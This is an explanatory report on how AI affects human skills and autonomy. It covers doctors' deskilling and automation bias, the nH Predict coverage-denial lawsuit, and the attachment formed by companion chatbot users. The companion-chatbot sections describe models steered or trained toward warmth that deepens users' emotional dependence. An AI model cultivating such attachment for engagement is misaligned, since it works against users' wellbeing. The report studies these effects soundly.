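| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and the figures in brackets give the plausible range. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing access to it.

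As far as the trial can show, the less experienced doctors neither lost skill nor learned much from the software. Their detection rate was 31.9% before the AI and 36.3% after it was removed, which looks as if they kept more than half of their gain, but the odds ratio of 1.03 shows almost no change. The average rose because different doctors did most of the examinations in the last phase. Three of the seven, all with fairly low detection rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI was gone. If each doctor had found polyps at the same rate as before the AI, the group's average would still have risen to about 35.8%.

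The patients whom the less experienced doctors saw in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find polyps more often in patients like these, and the odds ratio adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. The change in patients could therefore hide a small loss of skill.

For the experienced doctors, "no significant change" is compatible with a lasting fall from 28.3% to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. A fall of six percentage points, as in Poland, would have taken them to about 22%, just outside that range. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large lasting loss after months of AI use, but poor evidence against a loss of two or three percentage points. The average over the whole phase could also hide a dip in the first weeks after the AI was removed.

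### Why the two studies may disagree

Pedersen and colleagues think the results differ mainly because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, both results could be right, and the loss fades once doctors stop using AI. That would still leave a problem for clinics that plan to keep their software, because their doctors would have to work without it during an outage, before their skills had time to recover.

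The amount of exposure does not explain the difference well. The Norwegian doctors averaged 134 examinations each with AI, and the Polish doctors about 39, not counting those in a short introductory period. If more exposure did more damage, the Norwegians should have lost more skill. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked the software, particularly its sound signal. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the Norwegian results may not apply to doctors who rely on AI heavily.

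The two studies also counted different things. The Polish clinics counted adenomas of any size, confirmed in a laboratory. The Norwegian clinics counted polyps of any type that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm across. In one trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors who lose the software mainly start to miss the smallest growths, which are also the least dangerous, little of that decline would appear in the Norwegian figures.

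A third study makes the timing explanation less certain. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one center for three years after AI arrived and found that they performed no worse in examinations without it. Like the Polish doctors, they were still using AI for other patients, yet those who had started with high detection rates improved. The research team included developers of the software, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons besides AI. Even so, the Polish result now looks less like a general rule for doctors who work with AI.

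All three studies concern the same narrow task, and the Polish and Norwegian doctors used AI for only months. Longer use may harm skills more. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They might have relearned them quickly, since they had known them once.

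### Trainees who never learn

A trainee who has always worked with AI may have no earlier skill to recover, a problem called never-skilling. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) quotes Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston hospital, on this fear. He says some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years of training.

In colonoscopy, the little evidence there is suggests that training with AI does not leave doctors less skilled without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 examinations that each of six Polish doctors did alone and without AI. Three had trained with AI and three without it. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem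 to have spent about a minute longer looking, though more than a third of the times were missing. They may have learned to be thorough from the software's frequent alerts.

The study included 6,000 patients, enough to measure each doctor's performance well, but it compared only three doctors with three others. Detection rates among trainees elsewhere have ranged from 14% to 36%, so the AI group may just have included better endoscopists.

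Surgical trainees have had similar results. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practiced robotic stitching on a model of a kidney wound while AI showed them the path an expert would take. When later tested without this guidance, they did better than other trainees.

Scientific American describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers carried out a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had particular trouble finding errors in code. This resembles the Turkish school experiment, in which students who could get answers from a chatbot learned less than those who could only get hints.

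The kind of help the AI gives probably explains much of this. Software that marks a polyp shows trainees what they should have noticed, and they still have to steer the camera, examine the spot and decide what it is. A chatbot that gives a diagnosis can do the part of the work they most need to practice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a hypothetical trainee surgeon whose software classifies every fracture and recommends how to fix it. The trainee could become very good at checking answers without learning to produce them. The good results from colonoscopy are therefore weak evidence about trainees who learn to diagnose with a chatbot.

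Never-skilling in diagnosis is still mostly a fear. In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but the survey did not measure skill. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, sees little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling. Laurah Turner, who leads AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, says in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) that nobody has yet done the matched comparisons that would settle the question.

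Some educators would rather not wait for them. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that trainees should perhaps have restricted access to AI in patient care until they have basic clinical competence. The restriction would do little harm if AI turned out not to damage trainees' skills, provided supervisors caught the mistakes the AI would have prevented.

### How obstetricians lost the skill of breech birth

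A generation of doctors has already missed learning one skill, how to deliver a breech baby vaginally. About 4% of babies are breech at the end of pregnancy, with their feet or bottom down instead of their head. Obstetricians and midwives used to deliver many of them vaginally, which takes practice. In 2000, a large study called the Term Breech Trial found that fewer babies died or became seriously ill when doctors planned a caesarean instead. Vaginal breech births quickly became rare, so doctors and midwives had fewer chances to learn how to attend one.

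The case for caesareans later became less clear, because babies did about equally well in the long term either way and critics questioned the trial. Several countries changed their guidelines to support vaginal breech birth for carefully selected women. But by then, according to *Women's experiences of breech birth decision making*, many clinicians who wanted to offer it lacked the skill.

*The feasibility of team care for women* reports that in the United Kingdom, more than 96% of babies who remain in the breech position are now born by caesarean. *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience*, a study from Frankfurt, gives a more general estimate of over 80%. *The Use of 360° VR Video, Educational Videos, and High‐Fidelity Physical Models* cites an Australian survey in which only 48.1% of trainee obstetricians felt confident about vaginal breech birth.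 The caesarean rates reflect more than lost skill, since some women prefer a caesarean and some doctors fear being sued.

The profession could lose this skill even if no individual obstetrician forgot it. Those who had it kept it for years, but they had few births at which to teach it, and eventually they retired. In 2015, *Women's experiences of planning a vaginal breech birth in Australia* described many clinicians finishing their training with little or no experience of vaginal breech births. The loss also reinforced itself. A vaginal breech birth is safer with a skilled attendant, so as skilled attendants became scarce, a caesarean became the more sensible choice, which left trainees with even fewer vaginal breech births to learn from.

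A profession can therefore lose a skill that any of its members could still learn. Tests of individual doctors would miss this kind of loss. Even if the Norwegian endoscopists had all recovered their skills fully within a week, that would not be evidence about a hospital in 2050 whose doctors had never worked without AI.

The skill is still needed because some breech babies go unnoticed until labor is well under way, when it may be too late for a caesarean. Clinicians now learn to handle these births mainly on emergency training days, using physical models.

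Attempts to rebuild the skill have had some success. In the British OptiBreech project, hospitals gave a small number of staff extra training and flexible hours so they could be there when a woman went into labor. They attended most planned breech births, even at hospitals with very little previous experience. The project's researchers think the approach works best with a dedicated clinic, a specialist midwife and a lead obstetrician. Concentrating the births in a few places, as the Frankfurt study also describes, gives each attendant enough practice, but it doesn't restore the skill to every maternity ward.

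So the loss could be reversed. But more than two decades after the trial, it has become nearly irreversible in practice for most hospitals, because few have been willing to pay for the training and extra staff time.

The comparison between breech births and AI has limits. Obstetricians gave up vaginal breech births because of evidence that caesareans were safer, and a caesarean replaces the whole birth, so they no longer get any practice at the vaginal method. An endoscopist using AI still does the entire examination. Mammography is a closer match, because AI leaves radiologists with fewer images to read. Unlike births, though, mammograms can be stored, so trainees could still practice on them.

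### The trial that would settle the matter

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it, in random order. These trials would deal with the change in patients that makes the Polish result hard to interpret. But they work best when the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins, and researchers still need to find out whether it does.

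A better design would randomly assign clinics to work with or without AI for several years. Both groups would include experienced doctors and new trainees. At regular intervals, all of them would do examinations without AI, and researchers would record how long they looked and what they found. After perhaps five years, the clinics with AI would give it up for a year or more. Frequent measurements from the first week after that would show whether any loss was a brief lapse of attention, a decline that practice repaired, or a lasting gap. The trainees' results would show whether people who had learned with AI could catch up with those who had learned without it.

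A third group could use AI but work without it one day a week, which would test whether regular practice protects skill.

The trial would have to be large. Researchers would need about 800 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, and about 3,400 to have the same chance of finding a fall from 28% to 25%. Both numbers would have to be higher to allow for differences between doctors and clinics.

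It would also have to start while clinics are still willing to go without AI. That still seems possible in colonoscopy. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation about the software in 2025, because it is very uncertain whether the software prevents cancer or deaths in the long run. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried it for three months, saw no improvement in detection and stopped using it.

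## Whether doctors keep the authority to overrule AI

Zhou's unit was free to give up its colonoscopy software. Other doctors may have to follow a program's advice even when they can see that it is wrong for a patient, because the hospital insists or because an insurer will pay for nothing else. The authority to overrule a program is in one way easier to restore than skill, since a hospital could return it with a memo and nobody would need retraining. But doctors can't restore it themselves, so the loss lasts until the hospital or insurer decides to reverse it.

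### Seven parts of a doctor's autonomy

*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) uses Schulz and Harrison's model, which divides doctors' autonomy into seven parts. The first four are clinical and the rest are not. The table shows the possible effects of AI that the paper lists for each part.

| Control over | Possible effects of AI |
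|---|---|
| Which patients to accept | None listed |
| Diagnosis and treatment | More certainty and expertise, or less say in decisions |
| Evaluation of one's work | Software that audits decisions afterwards; liability for AI's advice |
| Other professionals | Higher or lower status; pressure from colleagues and superiors to use AI |
| Specialty and place of work | AI could replace some specialties |
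| Earnings | None listed |
| Kind and amount of work | Less paperwork, or more time spent entering data and fixing errors |

The two gaps probably reflect a lack of research, because earlier interview studies covered only some of the seven parts. Software that sorts patients by urgency could affect whom a doctor sees, and an insurer's software can affect the doctor's income by denying payment for treatment.

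Doctors can lose one part of the control they have over their work while formally keeping another. Suppose a hospital lets its doctors override a diagnostic program at any time, but uses the time the program saves to double the number of patients each doctor sees. Under the rules, the doctors still control diagnosis, but they have lost control of their workload and no longer have the time they would need to disagree with the program.

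### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A doctor with this bias has the authority to overrule the machine but doesn't use it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

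The doctors offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

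These averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. However, no doctors in the trial worked without AI. On the flawed cases, one group received bad advice while the other received good advice, so part of the gap may come from help that the first group missed. Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

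In a small study that Sánchez describes, the same ten British specialists read 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. In a separate experiment, 27 radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Both studies included far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see, so they are good evidence that AI errors can mislead doctors but weak evidence of how often patients are harmed as a result.

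Doctors also defer to people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. But a widely used program can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors, far more than a mistaken colleague would mislead.

The bias can be reduced. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion, so a hospital could have them write down a diagnosis first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a different remedy on 72 doctors, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on past tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher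 than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. But the ratings came from three other AI models, so the doctors were still relying partly on AI to decide when to distrust ChatGPT.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't. Some doctors make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers did. According to an article in Medical Economics, distrust of algorithmic advice is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

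### Pressure from employers and the law

A doctor may see that an AI's advice is wrong and follow it anyway, because disagreeing is risky. According to Sánchez, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Court decisions will have to show which of the two mistakes exposes a doctor to greater liability.

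The medical ethicist Daniel Sokol, whom Sánchez cites, recommends that doctors be able to justify following or rejecting the AI's advice, and that they record their reasons in both cases. If a hospital demands reasons only from doctors who reject the advice, disagreeing will take several minutes instead of one click, and tired doctors will tend to agree.

It can still be fair to ask doctors for their reasons when they overrule AI. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors should keep clinical authority and that forced automation should be banned. It also says that a doctor who refuses, without justification, to use a tool known to reduce errors is failing in a professional duty. Doctors would lose their authority under a system in which good reasons made no difference.

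Money is another source of pressure. One hospital doctor interviewed by Grosser and colleagues expected health insurers to favor "listening to AI" and worried about where that would lead. Nobody seems to have measured how often employers or insurers push doctors to comply. The best-documented dispute concerns an American insurer.

### The dispute over nH Predict

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which provide Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people over 65. When a patient leaves the hospital for a nursing facility, the plan pays only while the patient needs daily skilled care there. A company called naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, has managed this care for UnitedHealthcare since 2019. The naviHealth program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay.

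In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that it used an AI tool, nH Predict, in place of doctors to cut off coverage, although its plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. Zachary (2026) reports in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* that they also allege more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. Social media posts in September 2026 described an AI with a 90% error rate, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. But the alleged reversal rate covers only appealed denials, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

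UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps patients and staff plan care. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work directly with patients and may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, reviews the patient's records and decides. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool does not make coverage determinations.

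Both accounts could be partly true. A physician might sign every denial while the algorithm's projection largely determined which cases that physician saw. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length. If that is right, a coordinator who thought a patient needed another week could approve it but had a reason not to. The patient's own doctor could recommend the extra week but couldn't make the insurer pay for it.

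A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth's services and software, nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare began using both at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed. It also doesn't show how many of the patients who were denied care needed it.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but let the claims for breach of contract continue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations,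 but it does not have to hand over the source code.

No court has decided whether nH Predict took the place of doctors. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Under the district court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after they sued. A court may eventually correct the practice, but three of the eight named plaintiffs are already the estates of people who have died.

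### What doctors want

The largest recent survey on AI prescribing covered 2,708 physicians in 14 Chinese provinces (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*). Asked to choose between their own autonomy and an AI model's clinical efficacy, 65.8% chose autonomy, but 78% expected to be ready within five years to use AI that prescribes drugs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most doctors would accept such AI if they could overrule it. The survey didn't measure how much efficacy a doctor would give up to keep control, because it offered only a choice between the two.

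Those preferences may change. Physicians who used medical AI a lot were far more likely to belong to a group that Zhang and colleagues call optimists, and optimists were more willing to put efficacy ahead of autonomy. This may be because doctors who like AI use it more. But if using AI changes doctors' minds, they may gradually stop wanting the authority they now defend.

The interview studies are small but give more detail. Grosser and colleagues spoke to seven German hospital doctors who had used AI to choose antibiotics for sepsis. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, and all said AI should not replace doctors as decision-makers. A few would doubt their own competence if the AI disagreed with them. The 20 Dutch hospital doctors in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* (Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) were more worried, including about having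 less room for independent judgment and about threats to their professional autonomy.

Doctors in these studies also expect benefits from AI. All seven German doctors thought it would save time, and most expected it to cut costs, for example by avoiding unnecessary procedures. The Dutch doctors hoped it would help with documentation and combining data, which could free time for patients. In the Chinese survey, 72% expected better care and 67% fairer access to it.

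These views are more reliable about some threats than others. Doctors should notice when a manager tells them to follow the software. They are much less likely to notice automation bias, since someone who has accepted wrong advice usually thinks it was right. The German doctors' confidence is therefore weak evidence that they would catch the software's mistakes.

### Laws that keep a person in charge

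California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from denying, delaying or changing care based solely on AI. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must review and decide each question of medical necessity (Brown and Grimm, 2025, *Healthcare AI 2025*). Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own laws on insurers' use of AI later that year.

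California's law may have changed less than its name suggests. Existing law already provided for licensed clinicians to make these decisions, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The act also protects the judgment of the insurer's reviewer, who can still overrule the patient's own doctor. It probably would not have helped the plaintiffs in Minnesota, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. Federal guidance for those plans is similar to the California law, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024).

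There is little public evidence on whether the act has changed what insurers do. Insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in the year before the act took effect, according to Word & Brown's *New California Law Prohibits Using AI As Basis To Deny Health Insurance*. Comparing that figure with later years would not show whether the act made a difference, because insurers also deny claims for reasons such as missing paperwork. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

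Utah has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026 it began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew some common prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Many doctors might not object, since 55% of those in the Chinese survey named decisions about continuing a current treatment as a suitable place to start. The scheme is a pilot, so the state could end it fairly easily now, but that would be harder once clinics had stopped employing people to handle renewals.

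### Detecting authority that exists only on paper

When a rule requires a doctor to make the decision, the doctor can comply just by signing. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If it was accurate, licensed physicians made all of those decisions but used medical judgment in almost none of them.

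Sánchez suggests monitoring how often doctors override AI, though researchers would first have to test whether this is a reliable warning sign. The rate alone can mislead, because if a program is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors override it in 5%, they may still be overriding it in the wrong cases. A hospital could have independent experts judge a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI or the doctor had said, then count how often doctors rejected bad advice and how often they rejected good advice. If doctors rejected less and less of the bad advice over the years, they would be losing either the ability to recognize it or the freedom to act on it.

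A hospital trying to tell automation bias from pressure to follow the AI could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. A doctor who records the right diagnosis and is then persuaded by a wrong one from the AI is showing automation bias. One who still believes the first diagnosis but follows the AI is probably under pressure. Confidential interviews could help to distinguish the two. Better training or warnings might help the first doctor, while the second needs a different manager or contract.

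Researchers could also check an employer's records to see whether staff who often overrode the software received worse evaluations, lower pay or more discipline than colleagues whose decisions were no better. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of this kind. It would also help to know how often UnitedHealth's medical directors approve care in the cases that reach them. If they almost never do, either the coordinators refer only cases that clearly don't merit approval or the physicians' review makes little difference. Independent doctors could find out which by reading a sample of the files.

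## Whether chatbots weaken human ties, and what happens when they are withdrawn

Someone who uses a companion chatbot can delete it, unlike a doctor whose hospital requires them to use its software. But when companies have removed these chatbots, many users have grieved, protested or looked for a replacement.

### How a chatbot could weaken ties between people

The process that people fear goes roughly like this.

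1. A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little, seldom disagrees and needs nothing in return.
2. Friends come to seem slow and demanding by comparison, so the user contacts them less.
3. The user gets less practice at listening, apologizing and putting up with disagreement. Meetings with friends go worse and become even less appealing.
4. The friends make other plans, or turn to chatbots themselves. When the user wants company again, fewer people are free.

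Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue in *Tool or Companion?* that training that rewards warm, agreeable replies encourages people to rely on chatbots emotionally, but they say little is known about the long-term effects.

Few people seem to plan a relationship with a chatbot. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analyzed 1,506 of the most popular posts in an online community for people with AI partners. Many members had started using a chatbot for a practical purpose and became attached by accident. Members often said the relationship made them less lonely, but a community that exists to support such relationships will tend to favor happy stories.

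If chatbots make a user lonelier or more awkward, that user is harmed. A change in social norms would also affect people who never use chatbots. If nearly everyone talked to a chatbot after a bad day at work, phoning a sister about it might come to seem like an imposition, and people who had never used a chatbot could have nobody to phone.

Researchers can test for harm to individuals by giving chatbots to some people and not others. Such a trial would probably miss a change in social norms, because both groups live among the same friends and face the same expectations.

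Chatbots might also strengthen ties between people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites early evidence that people can rehearse conversations with a chatbot, gain confidence and use what they learned with other people.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship. They recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that roughly matched the census. Each participant talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

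The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern they could add to the model's internal activity to make it joke, talk about its feelings and take a personal interest in the user. Subtracting the pattern made the model formal and distant. They used it to make five versions, from very warm to very cold, and randomly assigned people to a version and to a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

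In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. But their sadness when conversations ended rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and by more with warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

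So people can enjoy a chatbot less and still want it more. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones, or one for every 11 if people also discussed personal matters.

Warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness or social life. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on loneliness and on contact with friends and family into a single score. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.04 of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance.

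This is good evidence that a month of light use of a warm chatbot does not make people lonelier than a month with a cold one. It can't rule out a harm common to both kinds, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. A second trial, with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, offers a comparison, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random. Ten minutes a day also leaves plenty of time for friends, and people who talk to a companion for hours may be affected differently.

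The trial does hint at how norms might shift. On a scale from tool to friend, people given warm versions rated their chatbot about 14 points closer to a friend than people given cold versions did. Their interest in having an AI companion in future was also about 6 points higher. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, which scored 0.5 on a warmth scale where the warmest version scored 1. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 already scored 0.28.

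### Chatbots compared with people

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities. Some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

After two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to the chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal. The result suggests that chatbots may do harm mainly by replacing contact with people, who, unlike Sam, can become friends.

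Another trial used Replika, a popular companion app. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games for three weeks. Replika made no overall difference to their loneliness or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people, but this was their own judgment.

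None of these trials found that chatbots made people lonelier. However, the researchers assigned the chatbots, and people told to talk to Replika for three weeks may become less attached to it than people who sought it out.

People can quickly feel close to an AI, especially if they think it is human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German students answered questions and read a partner's answers to the same questions. The partner's answers came from either real people or a language model playing fictional students. When the questions were personal and students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real people, by 4.48 to 3.85 on a nine-point scale. The AI wrote more about feelings and relationships than the real people did, although it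 invented all of this material.

Other students, who were told that their partner was an AI, wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but they still felt closer at the end than at the start. The paper's title says that AI did better "only when labelled as human", but the direct test of whether the label changed AI's lead was inconclusive. The partners' answers were written in advance, so the experiment tested first impressions, not real conversation.

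Requiring chatbots to identify themselves could protect people from deception and might weaken attachment a little. It would not prevent attachment, because users of companion apps already know they are talking to software.

### Why lonely users don't prove that chatbots cause loneliness

Surveys can reach people who started using chatbots by choice. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed the participants and found that about 33% had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

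Some groups of users are unusually lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of students with AI companions in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar groups of students.

The link between companion chatbot use and loneliness doesn't show which came first. Lonely people have more reason to try a chatbot. Bullying, illness or a move to a new town could also make someone both lonelier and more likely to use one.

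The same difficulty affects a trial by MIT and OpenAI, even though it followed people over time. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. At the end, people who had used it more were lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial levels of loneliness and socializing.

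However, the researchers randomly assigned only the topic of conversation and whether people typed or spoke. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both changes. A trial that randomly capped some people's use would be more informative.

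### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

When a company withdraws a chatbot, its users lose it whether or not they wanted to stop using it. Researchers can therefore treat the withdrawal as a natural experiment, an event they don't control but can study somewhat like a trial. It tests the effect of losing one particular chatbot, not of having none, because users can usually download a replacement.

In February 2023, after action by Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that users could still talk to their companions but described them as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Posts like these show how upset people were, but not how long they stayed upset or whether they spent more time with other people afterwards. The protests partly succeeded, and in March 2023 the company restored the feature for people who had joined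 before February.

Later that year, a smaller companion app called Soulmate shut down completely, with about a week's notice. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 58 of its users around the time of the closure. Many spoke of the loss as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

Withdrawing a general-purpose chatbot can cause the same reaction. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the #Keep4o protest that followed. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said people depended on it for things like work.

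The posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so they are weak evidence of how common such attachment is among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, or of how long the distress lasted. The protest led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back as an option within days, and the company did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Although any user could have stopped using GPT-4o at any time, OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw it failed.

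Restoring a withdrawn chatbot relieves users' distress, but it may also prolong their attachment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about the end of AI relationships in five Reddit communities. Users who thought a change could be reversed tended to get stuck trying to fix their companion. Those who ended the relationship themselves seemed more at peace with the ending, perhaps because they were less attached to begin with. But one married man with children, who deleted his chatbot because he was spending so much time with it, wrote that he felt empty and broken.

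### How long the distress lasts

Do and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure what happens after a withdrawal. They listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company removed or changed an AI companion. For the 19 with enough data, they compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before with posts from the 14 days after. They used software to search about 7 million posts and comments for language associated with different kinds of distress. They also used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes unrelated to companions.

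| Kind of distress in posts | Rise in odds when the disruption began | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | -1.2% to 25.3% |
| Stress | 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |

Of these three, only stress showed signs of fading on average, by about 0.4% a day. At that rate, the increase would take about 15 days to disappear, but the data cover only 14 days.

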